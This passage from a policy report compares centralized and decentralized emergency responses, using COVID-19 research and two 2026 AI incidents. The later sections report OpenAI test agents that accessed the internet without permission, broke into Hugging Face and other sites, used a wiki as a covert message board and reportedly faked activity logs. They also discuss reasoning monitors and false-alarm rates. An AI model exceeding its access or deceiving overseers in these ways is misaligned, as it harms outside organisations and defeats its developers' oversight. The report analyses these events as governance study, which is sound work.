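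Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use disasters for their own ends. In the Dominican Republic, Rafael Trujillo used a hurricane early in his rule to declare martial law and impose emergency taxes. His dictatorship became one of the longest in the region.

The finding counts against the view that more power generally means a better response. But it doesn't prove that the powers caused deaths, because the link was much the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. States with sweeping emergency clauses may simply tend to have poor rescue services as well. Presidential democracies, which give one elected person a strong position, did better than most at saving lives.

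### How governments use the powers

By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half of the world's total, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) compared them with the governments that hadn't. Governments were more likely to declare an emergency if doing so gave them more power, while the number of hospital beds made no difference. The paper concludes that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but this overstates its result, since governments with more recorded infections were also more likely to declare an emergency. The paper didn't test whether the declarations saved lives.

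They found that 52% of autocracies whose constitutions offer many emergency powers arrested journalists in those months, compared with 16% of autocracies whose constitutions offer few. But governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to act against the media, so here too the difference may come from the kind of state that has these powers rather than from the powers themselves.

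Some governments break their own emergency rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely to declare emergencies unlawfully. During the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were more common among democracies. Countries with a better record on the rule of law were also at higher risk.

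New Zealand helps explain this odd result. Its High Court ruled that the government's order to stay at home was justified but had no legal basis during the first nine days of the 2020 lockdown. That breach is much less serious than jailing a reporter, but both count the same in a tally of unlawful emergencies. Still, governments in a hurry do overstep written limits, even where courts are strong, and a world AI authority might have no court above it.

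### Were autocracies faster?

*COVID-19 and democracy* (Sorsa and Kivikoski, 2023) reviews 94 articles from roughly the first two years of the pandemic. These include four comparisons of how quickly governments acted, by Lins and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Chiplunkar and Das, and Sebhatu and colleagues.

| Study | Countries | Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lins and colleagues | 168 | Time from the first confirmed case to a strict isolation rule | Much the same in democracies and autocracies | A country that tests little finds its first case late |
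| Chen and colleagues | 152 | How quickly restrictions tightened | The level of democracy didn't predict it | Rapid tightening can mean a late start |
| Chiplunkar and Das | 125 | Strictness of containment and health measures | Non-democracies were stricter before their first case; democracies caught up on containment within a week and overtook them on health measures | Sorts all countries into two groups |
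| Sebhatu and colleagues | Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | The day on which a country adopted a measure | Stronger democracies were slower, but followed other countries' lead more | Nearly all members are democracies |

Chiplunkar and Das offer the best evidence that deliberation slows a response. A week's lead would be half of a two-week AI emergency. Toshkov and colleagues also found, in *The value conflict between freedom and security*, that freer European countries reacted more slowly. Dempere, however, compared 156 countries and found that the most democratic ones responded fastest, although they imposed milder restrictions. The findings probably differ largely because the researchers measured response time from different starting points. Most of them also took their dates from a database of the rules that governments announced, and an announced rule may have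 little effect on what people do.

### Infections and deaths

Deaths are harder to compare than dates because each government counts its own dead. In Sorsa and Kivikoski's review, most studies link democracy with more recorded infections, but the findings on deaths are mixed. Annaka compared 108 countries and found that authoritarian states didn't consistently have fewer deaths. Countries with more transparent data consistently reported more deaths, which suggests that part of the autocracies' apparent success was undercounting. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* raises serious doubts about the death figures from China, Russia and Venezuela, among others, but finds no clear advantage for democracies either. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* cites a pre-COVID analysis by *The Economist* of epidemics since 1960, which found lower average death rates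 in democracies.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) made the most careful attempt to get around the counting problem in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in *The Lancet*. They used estimated infections in 177 countries up to 30 September 2021, based on deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys, and corrected for deaths that governments had missed. They then adjusted for conditions no government could quickly change, such as season, altitude and income, and tested 28 other characteristics one at a time.

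Infection rates had no significant link with electoral democracy, government effectiveness or any of the preparedness scores. They were lower where people had more trust in each other and in government. If these links are causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

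Because the characteristics were tested one at a time, the result for trust may partly reflect low inequality and honest officials, which tend to go with trust. About 61% of the variation in infections also remained unexplained, and unmeasured factors could account for much of it.

COVID-19 deaths per head varied more than a hundredfold between countries, although most adopted similar measures. *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes* attributes this mainly to how readily each society responded as the danger grew. A central authority can order measures, but in a pandemic the result depends on how seriously millions of people take them.

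### Federal and unitary states

A federal state shares power with its regions, while in a unitary state the central government has the final say. This distinction is closer to the question of one decision-maker or many than the one between democracy and autocracy. Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, compared COVID-19 cases and deaths in 80 countries during 2020 and found that both were higher where regions had more authority. They reported an average of 69.2 deaths per thousand people in federal systems and 4.5 in non-federal ones.

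Shafi and Mallinson's death rates can't be right. Their figure for the United States is 351 deaths per thousand, which would mean more than a third of Americans died. The country recorded about 350,000 COVID-19 deaths that year, so the figures look like totals in thousands. Big countries are more often federal, and Shafi and Mallinson control for population density and age but not population size, so their result may mostly reflect size.

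Across up to 113 countries, federal states had somewhat more deaths per head than unitary ones. Countries with powerful regions also had more deaths up to September 2020, but this link was gone by June 2021, perhaps because governments had learned to work together. Countries whose political parties are organised nationally had fewer deaths throughout. Party ties may have helped officials in different governments coordinate when none of them could command the others.

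Some have drawn the opposite conclusion from comparing Britain and Switzerland. *Future Strategic Priorities of the Swiss Decentralized Healthcare System* credits Britain's central government with acting on 3 March 2020, when it had 51 cases, whereas federal Switzerland waited until 13 March, when it had 1,176. But Britain produced only a plan on 3 March. It didn't order people to stay at home until 23 March, ten days after the Swiss government had taken on powers to impose strict measures.

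Among federal and decentralized countries, the details of the arrangement seem to matter more than the amount of decentralization. Kuhn and Morlino (2021), in *Decentralisation in Times of Crisis*, tracked laws, political decisions and news coverage in Germany and Italy from March to August 2020. Germany, the more decentralized of the two, had fewer legal and political conflicts between its levels of government, but they did not measure lives saved.

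### Wuhan and New Zealand

China's response to COVID-19 suggests why the averages might be near zero. After SARS, China built an online system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to disease-control officials in Beijing. In December 2019, Wuhan's hospitals deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. National officials learned of the outbreak after somebody leaked the city's internal notices online.

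On 3 January 2020, police made Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates about a SARS-like illness, sign a reprimand for making false comments. The mayor of Wuhan later said on state television that he could release such information only with authorisation. On 14 January, the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that they faced the most severe challenge since SARS. Local officials had held the news back from Beijing, and Beijing then waited until 20 January to tell the public that the virus was spreading between people.

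*Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* cites Cai and colleagues, who blame China's strict top-down structure for the country's poor early warning and for keeping grassroots organisations and volunteers from helping.

Once the leadership had decided to act, the same structure was very effective. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that China had about one infection per thousand people by the end of September 2021, compared with 433 per thousand worldwide. Even if the true Chinese figure were fifty times higher, it would still be far below the world average.

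New Zealand, which has no states that could set their own rules, got a similar benefit from central command without the silence beforehand. The government closed the border to most foreigners on 19 March 2020 and began a national lockdown on 25 March, with about 200 known cases and no deaths. On 8 June it had no active cases. This is good evidence that one government with full authority can act fast and well, but Australia, which is federal, also kept deaths low. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* links Australia's low deaths to its states' freedom to lead their own responses while a new National Cabinet coordinated them. Being surrounded by sea probably helped both countries.

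### From countries to a world authority

If central power speeds up action but slows down warnings, a comparison of whole countries may miss both effects. For example, a hypothetical centralized country might take 20 days to pass a warning to the top and 3 days to act, while a decentralized one takes 8 and 15. Both respond on day 23. A country that combined the faster warning with the faster action would respond on day 11. The cross-country studies make it unlikely that central power has a large general advantage, but they don't show whether it helps at particular steps of the response.

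These samples are a poor guide to how a world authority would perform, because every country in them, federal or unitary, already has a government with final authority over its own territory. National governments can also copy their neighbours, as OECD members did early in the pandemic, whereas a world authority would have no peers to copy.

None of these data sets contains an AI emergency, and the pandemic data may understate what central power could do in one. A general halt would involve far fewer people than a lockdown, so trust between citizens would matter less and inspectors could enforce it more easily. But the inspectors would first have to learn what a model can do, and managers who expect to lose their company if they report it have much the same reason to keep quiet as the officials in Wuhan did.

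## Observed case: the response to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, its unreleased general-purpose model, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said it would not release the model generally but would give selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. No other event has come as close to testing how existing institutions cope with a sudden capability jump.

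### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

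The model's hacking ability came with general progress in programming and reasoning, as in the hospital case. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for hacking. Engineers with no security training asked it to look for flaws overnight and had a complete working attack the next morning, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026).

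Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of tasks, a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do the expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

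The average results look less like a jump. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Earlier models may also have already had a small chance of success that ten attempts didn't reveal. A model with a one-in-ten chance of taking over the network would fail all ten attempts in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of cases. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the institute couldn't say whether the model would beat a well-defended one.

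In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. The security firm Aisle reproduced some of its discoveries with older, cheaper public models, though Schneier accepted that turning a flaw into a working attack is a different matter, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. So finding flaws had probably been getting easier for some time, while the ability to carry out a whole attack was new. That new ability is a particular concern for a hospital with old software and nobody watching its network at night.

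### Anthropic's decision

Anthropic said it held the model back because it expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly or maliciously, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders, started with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

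This was a single-developer stop combined with a defensive response, and nobody proposed that other developers halt. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". That sounds like a joint decision, but although Anthropic had talked to US officials before the announcement, no law required it to tell them about the model or wait for their approval.

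### Who acted, and when

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Fed chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model. The meeting took place on Tuesday 7 April, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg and Sullivan & Cromwell, and the press reported it over the following days. It helped that the bankers were already in Washington for a board meeting of their trade group, according to OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks*.

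| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | US Treasury and Fed | Meet the heads of large banks |
| 10 April | 3 | Bank of Canada | Discusses the model with major banks |
| By 12 April | 5 | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and UK Treasury | In talks with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| 15 April | 8 | South Korea's financial regulator | Holds an emergency meeting with banks and insurers |
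| 15 April | 8 | Singapore's cyber agency | Publishes an advisory |
| 20 April | 13 | Hong Kong's banking regulator | Announces a taskforce and a new testing framework |
| 22 April | 15 | British financial resilience group | Declares the sector prepared |
| 29 April | 22 | Canada's banking regulator | Emails a warning to banks and insurers |
| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic | Extends access to about 150 more organisations |

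Most of these bodies used contacts they already had. The Bank of Canada raised the matter in its standing resiliency group, whose members include the finance department and the big banks (CFJC Today, *Anthropic’s Mythos shows need to ‘come to grips’ with AI risks*, 2026). Britain had the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, where the heads of the eight largest banks sit with the Bank of England, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. Reuters' *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) relayed the first news of the British talks five days after the announcement and ten days before the group met.

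In Asia, the Monetary Authority of Singapore told banks to install security fixes promptly and worked with the national cyber agency to support other critical services (Insurance Journal, *Asia Regulators Raise Scrutiny on Banks Amid Mythos AI Fears*, 2026). Hong Kong planned a taskforce of officials and companies, according to Murdoch and Ngui. India and Japan had also responded by 24 April (Regulation Asia, 2026). Regulators in at least nine jurisdictions had therefore taken up the matter within 17 days, without being ordered to.

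Holding a meeting is a modest achievement, though. South Korean officials spent much of theirs trying to understand the situation. The British group said on 22 April that the industry was "prepared for these developments", as James (2026) reported, but its members were assessing themselves, and a group responsible for public confidence in banks was unlikely to say otherwise. In mid-May, the British authorities warned that firms which had neglected basic security would become more exposed, but added in a note on the FCA's website that they were not introducing new expectations. On 4 June, the same resilience group advised that firms might need to fix flaws in days rather than weeks (A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026)). Since the sector still had to make that change on day 58, it was not fully prepared on day 15.

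Canada's banking regulator emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers, warning that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The public learned of the email only in July, after a request under Canada's access-to-information law, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*.

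Financial regulators reacted first because they can summon the banks they supervise and have done so in earlier crises. Few hospital systems have a similar routine, and none of Anthropic's named launch partners runs hospitals, though several make software that hospitals use. The warning might well reach the health ministry through the finance ministry.

### Who still lacked access at the end of May

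The Network as a body had no part in deciding who could use the model, and membership didn't bring access. Britain's institute was testing Mythos Preview in April, while two other members, Canada and the EU, had to ask the company. Canada's AI minister met Anthropic that spring, but The Logic reported that no Canadian department or company was on the list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security got access on 2 June (BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*).

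The EU took much longer to get access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament asked for access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. European Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of the month. On 1 June, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that Anthropic had then offered access, but that the two sides still had to agree on the conditions. ENISA began testing a later version, Mythos 5, in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on such models, but it has not said whether this helped ENISA get access. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had to wait for a private American laboratory to let it see a threat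 to its own infrastructure.

Even the Fed did not have the model three months after it had warned the banks, and its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told senators that he was still asking for it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). In 2008 the Fed had chosen which central banks to help, but now it had to wait for a company to decide whether to give it access.

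Lack of access mattered less for ordinary software than for specialised systems. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a hospital in Nairobi can install the same fix as one in Chicago without access to the model. But someone has to search a central bank's own payment software for flaws separately, and an agency that can't test a model has to rely on others to judge how dangerous it is. The organisations that Anthropic added in June came from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14 of those countries, but not Kenya or Singapore, which are both members of the Network.

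The US government's order of 12 June made this worse for a while because it also shut cyber defenders in partner countries out of the successor models, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early American testers, such as Cisco, kept access to the preview version. The one intervention with real legal force therefore stopped a developer, consistent with the Leviathan argument, but also hindered the defensive response.

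### How long was the head start?

Withholding the model gained time only until attackers could get something similar. By 13 May, 36 days after the announcement, OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute reported that day that a newer version of Mythos Preview had beaten GPT-5.5 in its tests. The newer version took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

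On 9 June, Anthropic launched models of the same class with safeguards against misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which outperformed the leading American models on some benchmarks, though those results don't establish that it was equally good at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about its hacking abilities. The head start lasted between one and five months, depending on what counts as a similar model.

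Access to the model may not have been completely secure. A news digest that included Woolf and Posadzki's *Canada joins Anthropic's Mythos AI preview program, Minister Solomon confirms* also listed a report that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to it through an outside vendor.

Defenders used the time to find many flaws but fixed far fewer. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had repaired under 1% of the flaws it had found. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company wrote that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the slow part. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who had fixed 75, or 14% (longform.social reproduces the figures). At that pace, fixing the other 455 would take about nine more months. This estimate is crude, since some of the reports were recent and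 maintainers may fix flaws without announcing it. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

A central authority would not have overcome this shortage either. It could have ordered software companies to put repairs first, but many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Orders would not give those volunteers more time, though money and help with writing the fixes might.

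### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017, shows what happens when the defence starts after the attack. It spread through a Windows flaw that the NSA had discovered and kept for its own hacking. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the NSA's tool for exploiting it.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British security researcher, noticed that the program kept trying to contact a web address nobody owned. He registered it for about $10 to track the infections. Its creators had written the program to stop if that address answered, so his purchase halted most of the spread within hours of the outbreak, though he learned this only afterwards. Microsoft also issued an emergency fix for old versions of Windows it no longer supported.

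No authority directed any of this. The National Audit Office later found that nobody in England was at first sure who should lead the health service's response, because the service had never rehearsed a national cyberattack. The informal network was fast but also lucky, since a program without that switch would have kept spreading. The episode also reflects poorly on a central authority, the NSA, which had known about the flaw for years and had a reason to keep it secret. Anthropic, by contrast, reported the flaws it found to the people who could repair them.

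### Did the network work, or was Anthropic lucky for everyone?

On the favourable reading, decentralized governance worked as it should in theory. A company raised the alarm, a government institute in another country confirmed it within weeks, and regulators on several continents warned their banks without waiting for a summit or a treaty. These bodies had different powers and knew different industries, and none needed another's permission. This reading seems right to me for the warning step, because the dates support it.

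The sceptical reading concerns the period before 7 April, when Anthropic found the ability, decided what to do about it and chose who would hear first. Its partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public knew it existed. If a company that publishes its models' weights had developed the ability first, nobody could have withheld it. If a less cautious company had, regulators might have learned of the ability from an attack. The regulators worked quickly after a public announcement, which is little evidence of how they would respond in those cases.

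Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play". Publicity may well have been part of the motive, since calling a product too dangerous to sell is effective advertising. If so, the episode is more likely to be repeated, because other companies want publicity too. OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a new model in May, while Anthropic was still resisting pressure (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*), and ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Competition can evidently make companies more open with governments, but it can't be relied on to make them withhold a model, because that costs them sales.

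Throughout the episode, governments had no dependable way to learn about such a model before its developer chose to tell them. Hersman's proposed fusion centre is meant to narrow that gap. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, expects the British institute to provide the independent appraisal in the next crisis, since both Washington and Brussels respect it. The institute earned that reputation with work like its Mythos evaluation. But in September, Anthropic reportedly left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so with any of its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. If that model had been the one with an unexpected new ability, British ministers would have had to rely on the company's own account of it.

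## Observed case: AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026

In April, Anthropic knew what its model could do and chose when to tell others. OpenAI was in a much weaker position in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of the month Anthropic had found similar incidents, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

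### Who noticed first

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, and that it had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whose system it was. According to DW, its co-founder Clement Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agent was so sophisticated.

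OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face through a separate alarm. After the attack ended, the agents kept working their way into OpenAI's own network. On 19 July a security alert flagged unusual use of credentials there, and staff began stopping the test runs. They traced the activity to their own agents and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table counts days from the start of the attack.

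| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | About 13 July (day 4) | 19 July (day 10), though one team had seen warning signs in late May |
| Stopped the activity | 13 July (day 4) | Began stopping test runs on 19 July (day 10) |
| Identified the source | Learned it from OpenAI | 20 July (day 11) |
| Told the victim | Was the victim | By 21 July (day 12) |
| Told authorities | Law enforcement, by 16 July (day 7) | The EU's AI Office, possibly before 21 July |
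| Told the public | 16 July (day 7) | 21 July (day 12) |

The alert went off three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI's timeline lists no check of its own test runs in between. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer to learn whose agent had attacked it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible, and OpenAI knew that its agents had recently reached the internet without permission, but no institution had the job of connecting the two facts. Hersman's proposed threat fusion centre would do roughly that.

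The defensive response was quicker. OpenAI notified the maker of the software its agents had exploited, gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for defence, and took the main model out of research use. OpenAI wrote in an update to its first announcement that on 28 July it was still contacting the owners of other services where the agents had used people's accounts.

### Eight weeks of warning signs

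OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, the security team opened an incident, closed the known gaps and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response didn't understand the significance of what the other team had seen. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

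This looks like a small version of what happened in Wuhan, where local staff had the information and the people in charge did not. OpenAI's managers had the kind of absolute authority over their own computers that Hobbes argued for, but it didn't help until they understood the problem. Once they did, they began stopping the runs the same day.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its agents in all training runs and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is a pre-agreed trigger of the kind Scarry and Mengesha recommend.

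The rule's success will depend on the number of false alarms. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that finding suspicious reasoning afterwards in one case is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions of runs. For example, a hypothetical monitor that checks a million runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 50 hours of staff time. Applying the rule only to severe alerts would reduce this work, but someone would have to decide what counts as severe.

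### The German website and RubyGems

The Hugging Face attack became public within a week. Two earlier incidents took more than three months.

OpenAI agents had permission to read DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, but not to post on it. They first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026). They then made more than 15,000 edits, using the site as a message board. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki*, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. Their report came out on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful edit.

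Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day, it acknowledged what its agents had done and said that such incidents needed more transparency, Satter reported.

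The second incident involved RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest.

Neither incident did nearly as much damage as the July attack, so a company might reasonably have ranked them low. But the agents first used the internet without authorisation on 26 May, 44 days before they attacked Hugging Face. GovAI recommends prompt reporting of near misses, and such a report might have led an outsider to ask why the tests were continuing.

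The researchers were able to find the German edits only because the agents had left them on a public site, and finding them still took three months.

### California

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, 20 days after OpenAI's disclosure, California's emergency office said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

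The incident most closely matches SB 53's category for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. According to METR's independent review, the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion didn't apply. It would be harder to determine whether the deception showed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe.

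Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An audit might have caught the weak monitoring, but a shutdown switch would have done little because the company didn't know it needed to use one.

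California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and members of Congress asked OpenAI for records with little success. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and the outside reviewers it chose to admit. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the alert on 19 July. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Regulators can therefore learn a good deal about the agents from the review, but very little about OpenAI's response.

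### The European Union

A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If so, OpenAI informed the Commission within about a day of linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI also filed a formal incident report with the AI Office. By early September neither OpenAI nor the Commission had said when it arrived, and accounts differ on what it covered. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mentions the report while covering the German website, and Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, takes it to be about that website. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that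 OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the German website, and had sent no formal report on RubyGems. Euractiv's account is more specific, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed the part about RubyGems. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and its enforcement unit had 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Commission's first information requests became public on 26 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

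OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By mid-October, it had sent both companies requests about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

On 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. An investigation can reasonably take that long, because its purpose is to establish what happened and perhaps to punish it. But in an emergency, the same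 office would have to decide whether to ask for a model's withdrawal, and it would probably need some of the same answers first.

### Did the AI Act cover the attack?

Küsters argues that the AI Act's exemption for research and testing covers the July attack, because OpenAI was running an internal test and had not released the main model. In his reading, the duty to report serious incidents applies to companies as providers of models already on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the most consequential AI security incident so far. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

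DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been released in Europe, so the Act requires OpenAI to secure it and report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch also consider the attack reportable. According to OpenAI, however, that model played a minor part. Its agents repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, while the unreleased model's agents did most of the damage. The Act therefore applies most clearly to the less harmful part of the attack.

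The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. Nobody at OpenAI planned the agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so the exclusion doesn't settle whether the exemption applies, even though Hugging Face is a real company.

The Commission may also argue that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, people familiar with its plans told Bloomberg. Lawyers had questioned in October whether the rules extend that far, because both companies' incidents happened in testing. Even if the lawyers are right, the companies can't safely ignore the Commission's questions. A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request or giving misleading answers.

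Küsters has the better argument about the unreleased model, though the released model's involvement may have been enough to require a report. The dispute probably didn't delay the warning this time, because OpenAI reported anyway. Hennis notes that signatories to the European code of practice accept that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes reporting easier when the law is unclear. But if only the unreleased model had been involved, the EU would have depended on OpenAI's goodwill for the warning.

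### The institutes and the Network

Before the attack, the British AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that such models were getting better at long hacking operations. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the attack showed these abilities also worked on real systems. The US government had also examined the model more closely than usual, and its launch was delayed at the government's request, according to DW. But the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and reviews tied to a release don't cover such a model.

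OpenAI's published accounts name the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as its outside investigators. They don't describe any role in the response for the American institute, the British one or the Network. The two institutes may well have helped in private, since much of their work with developers is confidential. The Network had no mandate to handle an incident. The voluntary American guidance for companies whose agents act outside their instructions did not come out until October.

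### The response chain in days

| Step | Mythos Preview, April | Hugging Face, July |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Anthropic found the ability in its own tests, before any known harm | 54 days from the agents' first unauthorised use of the internet to the alert |
| Warn | Partners had the model weeks before the announcement; heads of US banks met officials on the day | At most 2 days from the alert to Hugging Face and the public |
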